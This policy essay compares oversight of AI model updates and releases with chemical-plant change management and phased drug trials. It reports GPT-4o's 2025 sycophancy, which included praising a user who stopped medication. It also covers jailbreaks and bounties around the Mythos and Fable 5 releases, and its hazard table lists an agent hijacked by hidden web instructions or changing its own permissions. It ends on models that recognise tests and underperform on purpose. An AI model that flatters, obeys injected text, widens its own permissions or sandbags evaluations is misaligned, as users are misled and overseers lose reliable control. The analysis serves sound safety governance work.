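In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and made it flatter its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more useful because it also describes the review.

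The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

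The updated model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI went with the good results over the testers' unease and launched the update.

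The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model, which was endorsing people's doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. When one user wrote about stopping their medication and having a spiritual awakening, it replied "I am so proud of you", according to a CNN report quoted in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

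OpenAI said the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch and to announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with the promise to block launches over behaviour.

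A hazard study of the reward signal might have caught the problem earlier. With the guide word "more", a team would have asked what happens if the model agrees with users more than intended, and then noticed that no test would detect it. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so the team could easily have thought of this question. Unlike Nypro when it installed its bypass, OpenAI had a working earlier version to go back to.

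### What would count as a replacement in kind?

OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so under a loose management-of-change rule, staff might have treated it as routine maintenance. But a replacement in kind has to meet a design specification, and no model has one that is detailed enough. A list of passed tests is not an adequate substitute, since the GPT-4o update passed most of its tests too.

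The exemption should therefore cover only changes that leave the model's behaviour alone. Moving the same model, with the same prompt, tools and settings, to another computer of the same type would normally qualify, after a quick comparison of its answers. The following changes would not:

- **A new system prompt.** OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery within hours, so a prompt can presumably do as much harm as good.
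- **A new reward signal or further training.** Either can change behaviour in areas that the developer did not mean to affect.
- **A new tool.** An agent that could only read email can do new kinds of damage once it can also send it.
- **A newer model in the same product.** The replacement may score better on every test, but the old filters and monitors may not work as well with it.

The rule should also cover changes to filters, alarm settings and the people responsible for oversight. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists these, along with changes to the model and its tools, as changes that can alter a system's risks.

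A company can apply such a rule only if it knows which version it is running. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. One hazard was that calls to the model could go unrecorded. Another was that two parts of the same analysis could come from different model versions without anyone noticing.

### Which updates need a new assessment?

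The EU's AI Act calls a change that goes beyond routine maintenance a "substantial modification". The term applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which must pass an assessment before they go on the market. According to Schnurr, a later change is substantial if that assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

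One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. If it only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides, the software and training data stay the same but different people will get interviews. It is unclear whether the Act requires a new assessment in that case. The rules for most high-risk uses, including hiring, have not yet been tested because the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

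The concept works badly for general-purpose systems, which usually have no initial assessment for a stated purpose to compare a change with. The European Commission uses a different test for the models themselves. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original developer can train its model further without ever legally creating a new one, though its existing duties continue. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor measure of a change's effect, since a few well-chosen examples may alter a model's behaviour more than a long training run on similar data.

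*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes sorting updates by their likely effect. It draws on research by the Future Society, a policy organisation, which examined 143 published descriptions of updates by five developers from October 2023 to January 2025. The organisation judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase large-scale risks, while only 4.8% focused on safety. Under the proposal, an update that adds abilities or features, or brings the model to new platforms, would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor improvements would need a simpler assessment or none. Regulators would encourage safety updates.

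This is closer to management of change than the computing threshold is, but somebody has to classify the update before testing it fully. OpenAI would probably have put the GPT-4o update in the minor class. A safer rule would put any change to training or rewards in the stricter class until tests of the finished model showed no important change in its behaviour.

### A change request for a coding agent

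The five points in OSHA's rule can apply to a common request. Suppose a software company has 200 engineers, each with an agent that writes and tests code. Each agent runs about 100 commands a day and asks its engineer to confirm every one. The engineers find this tiresome, so the head of development asks to let the agents run all commands without confirmation.

The technical basis comes first. The head of development points out that the engineers approve 99.8% of the commands and presumably no longer read most of them. The argument is fair, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also warns that people get used to constant requests and stop paying attention. But the agents run 20,000 commands a day, so the engineers still refuse 40 a day. The reviewer looks up last week's refusals and finds that most of the refused commands were merely useless,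 but about two a day would have deleted data or exposed a password if they had run without confirmation.

The reviewer then holds a short HAZOP to examine the effect on safety. The agent is intended to run the commands its task requires, inside one project folder and on test data.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than intended | A wrong folder name in a delete command | The agent erases other teams' work | Nightly backup | Block changes outside the project folder |
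| Other than intended | A web page contains hidden instructions | The agent sends code to a stranger | None | Allow connections only to approved sites |
| As well as intended | A permission blocks the task | The agent finishes the task but also changes its own permissions | Monitoring | Keep the settings where the agent cannot change them |
| Late response | Monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm | The agent carries on in the meantime | None | Block dangerous commands before they run |

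The 30-minute delay comes from the scenario that Carlucci and colleagues analysed. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds can run 180 before the alarm, so monitoring cannot replace confirmation.

The reviewer therefore rejects the request as written and proposes a narrower one, using four categories from Doshi and colleagues. A program outside the agent always blocks some commands, such as deleting backups, and requires others, such as saving a copy before a large edit. The agent can read project files and run tests without confirmation, but still needs it to install software or interact with a live system. If 95 of each agent's 100 daily commands need no confirmation, the engineer has only five per agent to check and may actually read them.

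The company also has to update its operating procedures to tell engineers how to stop an agent and restore a saved copy. It must inform security staff and code reviewers of the change, since they may be relying on the engineers to have checked each command.

For the time period, the reviewer proposes a trial with 20 engineers for 30 working days. Their agents would run

20 × 95 × 30 = 57,000

commands without confirmation. If none did any harm, the rule of three would put the highest plausible rate of harmful commands at 3 in 57,000, or 1 in 19,000. With all 200 engineers, the agents would run 19,000 such commands a day, so even a perfect trial could not rule out one harmful command every day. The company therefore has to rely mainly on the blocks to limit the damage. The permission expires after the trial unless somebody renews it, and it ends early if the company changes the model or adds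 a tool.

Finally, the head of security authorises the trial instead of the head of development, who is responsible for delivery dates. The form also names the person who can withdraw the permission. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published documents named somebody who could widen an agent's use but nobody who could narrow it again. Before the trial starts, an engineer tells an agent to delete a harmless file in a forbidden folder, checks that the command fails, and practises restoring a saved copy.

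### Can reviews keep pace with updates?

A review like this might take several people a day or two. Developers change prompts, filters and tools all the time, and they could object that reviewing every change would delay improvements, including safety fixes. Schnurr also warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their systems. (The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.)

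The objection is weaker for major updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so an extra week of review for each would have caused little delay. The 143 updates that the Future Society examined come to fewer than two a month per developer. If the 61.1% that could increase risk all needed a full assessment, each developer would do about one a month. But these counts include only the updates that companies announced, and internal changes are probably far more frequent.

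A company can approve whole classes of smaller changes in advance, much as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The AI Act also exempts changes planned for in the initial assessment. The software company could let engineers add a command to the list of those that run without confirmation if it only reads files in the project folder. An engineer could then make and record such a change in minutes. An urgent fix, like OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt, could take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a reviewer approved it.

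Approving changes in advance is risky when they affect each other. OpenAI tested the parts of its GPT-4o update separately, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm about the patient. An update makes the first system more accurate and stays within its approved plan. But the second system was built around the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

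A company therefore also needs to test the complete system after a group of changes and, as the FDA recommends for AI devices, compare it with a fixed earlier version. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. For agents, Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules.

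AI may eventually do more of the reviewing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that language models do part of an STPA while people check the critical steps. But in tests of automated HAZOPs, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios language models produced made sense, according to *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026). Newer models may do better, but with results like these, a reviewer would spend most of the time saved discarding bad suggestions and would still have to look for hazards the model missed.

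## Could AI models be released in phases, as drugs are tested?

A hazard study finds only the problems that somebody on the team can think of. Drug developers look for unexpected ones by testing on a few people first. AI developers do something similar in a staged release, when they first limit a model's users or abilities and then expand them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to look for malicious use and study possible harms. Stages have no standard length, and substantial research can take weeks, months or years. A staged release resembles a drug trial only if the results of one stage can prevent the next.

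### The parts of a trial

Suppose a company has built an assistant that can read and answer email. Its trial might look like this:

| Part of a drug trial | Counterpart for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Starting dose | 1,000 users; the assistant can draft replies but not send them |
| Escalation rule | After two weeks without a serious problem, ten times as many users or permission to send, but not both at once |
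| Endpoints fixed in advance | Private information revealed; instructions ignored; time saved |
| Comparison group | Similar users, chosen at random, who keep the old version |
| Monitoring committee | Outsiders who see both groups' results every week |
| Stopping rule | One leaked password, or clearly more complaints than in the comparison group, sends everyone back to the old version |
| Reporting after release | Users can report harm, and the company passes on serious cases |

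The equivalent of a drug's starting dose is how many people can use a model at first and what it is allowed to do, and this can be close to zero. For high-risk uses in medical and research software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a "shadow deployment", in which the model works alongside the staff, who record its answers but don't act on them.

The escalation rule changes one thing at a time so that the company can tell what caused a problem. The right waiting time depends on how long the harm takes to appear. A leaked password may come to light within hours, but an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot could take months to develop, so a trial of a few days would miss it. Developers usually decide who moves up to the next level. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer the levels, which depend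 on the user's purpose: learning, exploration or frontier work.

A few developers have fixed endpoints in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework, which accepts a system for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest in fewer than half the cases in a test called MASK. Outsiders can check such numbers, but xAI's are lenient. The framework also lets xAI release a system if the expected benefits outweigh the risks found in testing. Drug trials have to measure benefits too, but *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, the AI Now Institute's summary of an expert discussion, points out that there is no agreed definition of effectiveness for AI.

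A company can easily create a comparison group by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model. This is useful for assessing harms that also occur without the new version, such as users' bad medical decisions. But the company learns only about what it measures, and OpenAI did not measure flattery in its small trial of the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI has since found a way to make part of this comparison before anyone uses the new model. Researchers take past conversations with an earlier model, replace the last answer with one from the new model, and count how often the new model misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tested the method on four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they recorded their predictions before looking at data from real use, as a careful sponsor does in a drug trial. *Predicting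 LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method predicted rates of misbehaviour substantially better than the tests OpenAI compared it with. Outsiders can also use the method with public conversations. OpenAI says the predictions were still surprisingly accurate when researchers replaced its private data with WildChat, a public collection. The method can't show how people will respond to the new model's answers, or what they will ask once they know it can do more.

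*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, notes that AI developers have no standard equivalent of a data monitoring committee. The closest proposal is in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. If the developer chose instead, testers might fear losing their access for publishing unflattering results. The board would also select a wider range of users than the developer might. To work like a drug trial's committee, it would also need regular access to the results, including those the company has not published.

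A developer could set up such a board by contract. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw from the agreement or move the work elsewhere. A drug trial sponsor that ignores its committee still has to answer to the FDA.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user typed in. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, explains that the intervals gave researchers time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

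Four research organisations studied the models between releases, and OpenAI summarised the main findings with the last one. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts on a ten-point scale, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95% of the largest model's texts, which the company considered too few to rely on the program alone. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of misuse.

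In August, OpenAI had written that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plan for the last step. In principle, a bad result could have stopped the release, but OpenAI had not said how bad it would have to be. The propaganda study did not stop it, and OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to go ahead. But small steps can add up, as they can with a plant's batch size. The rise since the version released in May was 0.84 points, more than four times the 0.19 points of the last step.

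By November, refusing to release the full model would have achieved little anyway, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed its plan partly to give other developers an example of a full staged release. It could not have reversed any step, because people had downloaded the models. A staged release can also end before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

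GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and some researchers thought OpenAI had made too much of it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." His institute had also released a model in stages.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a specific danger. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, without human help. OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-2 out of general caution, as Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos*.

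Anthropic released the model in stages, beginning with its own staff. Early signs of the model's abilities worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff on 24 February. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work only. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so the company made the decision outside the framework meant to govern such releases.

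By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. But of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers, only 75 had been fixed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes strange and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism, noting that many reports were recent and that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix helps attackers.

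The partners' work showed that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them, which was a good reason to give defenders more time. It showed much less about whether the public could use the model safely, because the partners were vetted organisations with no reason to attack anyone.

Anthropic made general release depend on better safeguards. On 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only selected partners received. In Fable 5, separate AI programs called classifiers look for dangerous requests about hacking, biology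 or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. A company manager told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the classifiers were deliberately cautious and would also catch some legitimate work.

Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards worked. It had offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, and nobody found one in over 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. A complete failure in these tests could presumably have stopped the release. However, Anthropic had not published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what changed between 2 June and 9 June. The company may simply have finished its tests that week.

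The US government stopped the release on 12 June, three days after it began, by imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and all the models tested, including a small one, could write the same code. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

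This episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within a day. It also shows why a stopping rule should exist before release, because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first of these.

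### A head start for defenders

Besides producing evidence, Project Glasswing gave defenders time, a benefit that drug trials don't have. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) modelled this as a race between attacker and defender over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write, test and release a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it.

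In the model, each task has a fixed chance of success per week, so the average wait is one divided by that chance. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

and the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

to send out a fix. The attacker is ready three weeks earlier. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's time rises to

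1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks

and the defender finishes first. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start would be 24 weeks, or 168 days, and would reduce the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

The argument for a head start is convincing, but the figure of 168 days is not reliable. Five simulated experts, all running on the language model GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose a penalty for each week of delay, and a higher penalty shortens the best head start. That head start falls to 12 weeks if the model has one flaw instead of two. Anthropic waited about nine weeks before it released Fable 5, though defenders keep their advantage for longer if its safeguards stop attackers from using its hacking abilities.

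### What do 300,000 safe conversations prove?

Suppose a developer gives a new model to a small group, and they have 300,000 conversations without a severe failure. By the rule of three, the highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

3 / 300,000 = 1 in 100,000.

If the developer then releases the model to the public, and people have 100 million conversations with it a day, there could be up to

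100,000,000 / 100,000 = 1,000

severe failures every day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that.

| Conversations without a severe failure | Highest plausible rate | Possible failures a day after release |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

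The last row needs three days of full public use, so no small trial could provide that evidence. But a gradual release can limit how many failures happen before the developer notices. If n conversations have gone well and the next stage has k times as many, the plausible number of failures in that stage is at most about

(3/n) × kn = 3k.

A tenfold increase therefore risks about 30 failures, however large the trial is. Going straight from 300,000 conversations to 100 million is a 333-fold increase and risks about 1,000 failures on the first day. An escalation rule could set k, the factor of increase, according to how much harm one failure does. If one failure could kill thousands of people, even k = 1 would be too much, and the developer would have to rely on other evidence.

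The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure, that the conversations are independent, and that later conversations resemble earlier ones. Independence is doubtful even with well-meaning users. If 3,000 people had 100 conversations each, and the danger is that some people become deluded after weeks of use, then the trial has 3,000 independent observations, not 300,000, and can rule out only a rate above 1 in 1,000 users.

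These assumptions do not hold for hostile users, so 300,000 conversations with ordinary users provide almost no evidence of how well the safeguards will withstand attackers. Suppose only one wording in ten million gets past the safeguards. Ordinary users will hardly ever type it by accident, but an attacker can use a program to try millions of variations, then reuse the one that works and post it online. The safeguards may then fail almost every time someone copies it.

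Developers can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model normally refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The highest probability rose in a regular way as the number of questions grew, so they could use 900 questions to forecast the risk from the most dangerous one among 90,000. In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures.

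The physician's essay proposes counting attackers instead of conversations. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 well-funded groups could misuse a model, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts by such groups, all without success. At $1 million each, the attempts would cost $3 billion, about 100 times the essay's estimate for a large drug trial. Tests with amateurs would be much cheaper. The company Lakera made a public game in which people try to trick a language model, and they have played over a million sessions.

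### Early users, rare harms and rivals

One objection to phased release is that early users may not resemble later ones. Glasswing's security teams were an extreme example, but customers who sign up for early access are also likely to be more experienced than the general public. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing some early users at random and paying others to attack the model. But the developer can't include people who will find a use for the model that nobody has thought of yet.

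A more basic difficulty is that rare harms may appear only after wide exposure. This is also true of drugs, but regulators still require trials because they reveal common harms while few people are at risk. To deal with rare harms, a developer needs to keep monitoring the model after release and be able to withdraw it.

Delay can also help rivals. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and they might release theirs without safeguards. A developer that waits may lose customers without making anyone safer. The longer the delay, the stronger this objection is. Going from 3,000 conversations to 300 million in tenfold steps, with a week for each, would take five weeks. That is short compared with a drug trial but almost half the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers could save some of that time as Pfizer did,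 by preparing the next stage while still watching the current one.

### Reporting harm after release

The rules for reporting AI incidents are new and mostly cover extreme events. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, which are mainly deaths, injuries and other harms connected with catastrophic risks, stolen weights or loss of control. GPT-4o's encouragement of a user who had stopped taking medication would probably not have qualified. The European code of practice is broader because it includes serious harm to a person's health, but the developer must first find out about the harm and connect it with the model.

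Some reporting is voluntary. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and it opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks. It also keeps all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and a similar one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draw mainly on news reports, so they miss harms that journalists don't report.

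A drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days, whether or not it believes the drug was the cause. This produces many false leads, but the company can't withhold a case by attributing it to something else. Health authorities also knew roughly how many teenage boys had received Pfizer's vaccine, so they could turn reports of myocarditis into a rate. Public collections of AI incidents generally don't include the number of people who used each version of a model. If they list 50 incidents for one model and ten for another, those counts alone don't show which model is more dangerous.

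## Where does the comparison fail for general-purpose models?

Health authorities could work out how often Pfizer's vaccine caused myocarditis because every dose was the same product. Reports about one AI model may each concern a different system, since customers adapt the model, connect it to tools and write their own instructions. This is one of eight differences that make a general-purpose model a poor match for a drug or a chemical plant. Several are smaller than they first appear, and some weaken the comparison with drug trials far more than the comparison with hazard studies.

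### A product that keeps changing

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so a trial from ten years ago still applies to the tablet a patient takes today. A model's behaviour depends on its system prompt, tools and any fine-tuning, as well as its original training. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies all along the distribution chain can alter a model in these ways, which leaves a regulator unsure what counts as a new product. These changes also make it harder to combine data from different deployments, whereas researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with a hip implant because the implants are alike.

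Suppose a developer's customers use ten kinds of system prompt, five sets of tools and four fine-tuned versions, which makes 200 combinations. If 300,000 trial conversations fall evenly across them, each combination has only 1,500. By the rule of three, a combination with no severe failure could still fail at a rate of

3 / 1,500 = 1 in 500,

although the trial as a whole seems to rule out anything above 1 in 100,000.

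Chemical plants change constantly too, which is why they have management of change. It works for AI as long as the company that makes a change also reviews it. Changes made by customers are harder to review, because the developer may never hear about them and the customers may know too little about the model to review them themselves. Chemical suppliers have the same problem. They send their customers a safety data sheet that lists a substance's hazards and the materials it must not touch, and the customer has to study the hazards of its own process. An AI developer could similarly state which changes would invalidate its test results.

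### No stated use

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure. That use determines what the trial measures, who takes part and how much risk is acceptable. Hair loss is a tolerable side effect of a cancer drug but not of a headache pill. A general-purpose model may write software for one person and discuss a divorce with the next, so a trial would have no single benefit to measure.

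Harms are also hard to define. Drug developers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure this. With AI, testers mostly look for harms that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug approval does not cover every use either, since doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such off-label use made up 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States, and that 73% of it had little or no scientific support. But a doctor who prescribes off-label knows the drug's side effects and usual dose from the original trials, can examine the patient, and may lose a licence over a bad decision. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical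 advice usually has no doctor checking the answer. Test results may also carry over from one use to another less well for models than for drugs. A drug that damages the liver will probably do so whatever the doctor prescribed it for, whereas a model that behaves well when writing software may still encourage a user's delusions.

A more promising approach is to assess harms and benefits separately. Some harms, such as revealing a password or falsely reporting that work is complete, do not depend on the model's purpose, so a trial can count them across all uses. Developers can test benefits for each product built on the model, as the maker of a fracture detector does. Hazard studies hardly need a stated benefit. A HAZOP at T2 would have examined what happens when the cooling fails, regardless of how customers used the fuel additive.

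### What do scaling laws predict?

An engineer can estimate from the heat balance how much harder a larger reactor will be to cool. AI developers have equations for scale too, but these predict something other than hazards. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so:

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same result as e raised to the power of the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code. That is a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had reached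 about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a scaling law of this form:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E, A and B are constants estimated from many training runs. Doubling the parameters reduces the second term by about a fifth, because 2^−0.34 ≈ 0.79. A developer can fit such an equation to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it.

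The equation does not predict what the model will be able to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains that total loss is predictable before training but that individual abilities can appear abruptly. One reason is that loss is an average. Suppose one fragment in a million in the test data concerns the production of viruses. If the model's loss on those fragments falls from 3 to 1, a large improvement, the average falls by only 0.000002.

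Abilities can also appear suddenly when a task has many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and at 98% in 67%. A tester who saw only the final result would see almost no success at first and then a rapid rise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early example in which small models appeared unable to do a type of arithmetic with remainders, and accuracy began to rise suddenly in models trained with more than 10²² operations. Testers can sometimes find a smoother trend by scoring each step separately, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that extrapolating task performance is still difficult even with careful scoring. Someone assessing a biological weapon threat also cares about whether the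 model can complete the whole task, even if its accuracy on each step improves smoothly.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often performance follows a simple trend as loss falls. It found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%) of 46 tasks from an earlier study. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small differences in method also mattered. On a test of common-sense questions, one study found a clean trend and another found that performance went up and down. These results show that a reviewer cannot assume a trend without checking it, but they come mostly from small models and ordinary benchmarks, so the 39% is not an estimate of how often developers could predict a dangerous ability.

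Loss is still informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if the mix of training data stays the same, even when they differ in size or design. In practice, developers change the mix and train the model further afterwards. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of abilities compiled by the developer Anthropic. The gap came from training after the loss was measured.

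Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards, agreeing not to cross a given limit until they can monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would resemble a limit on batch size, which reduces the danger even when nobody knows the exact hazard. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards shape the model. A developer that had reached the limit could do more reinforcement learning without crossing it. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one may mean something different at another.

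Developers might be able to forecast particular abilities instead. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text, would appear in individual training runs. Its predictions passed a test registered in advance. But continuing a pattern is a very simple ability compared with planning a cyberattack. Forecasts of rare failures are less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast how eleven models would respond to much larger sets of prompts. At some of the larger set sizes, the forecasts were too low for every model, in the worst case by a factor of 246, and bigger models were not consistently easier to forecast. Jones and colleagues had more success with 900 questions, so larger tests may help.

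The lack of an equation is mainly a reason not to borrow chemical engineers' calculations, since drug trials never depended on one. Even in chemistry, an equation covers only the reactions someone has measured, as the explosion at T2 Laboratories showed.

### Models that recognise tests

A chemical mixture reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. It might behave well because it expects testers to check its answers, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

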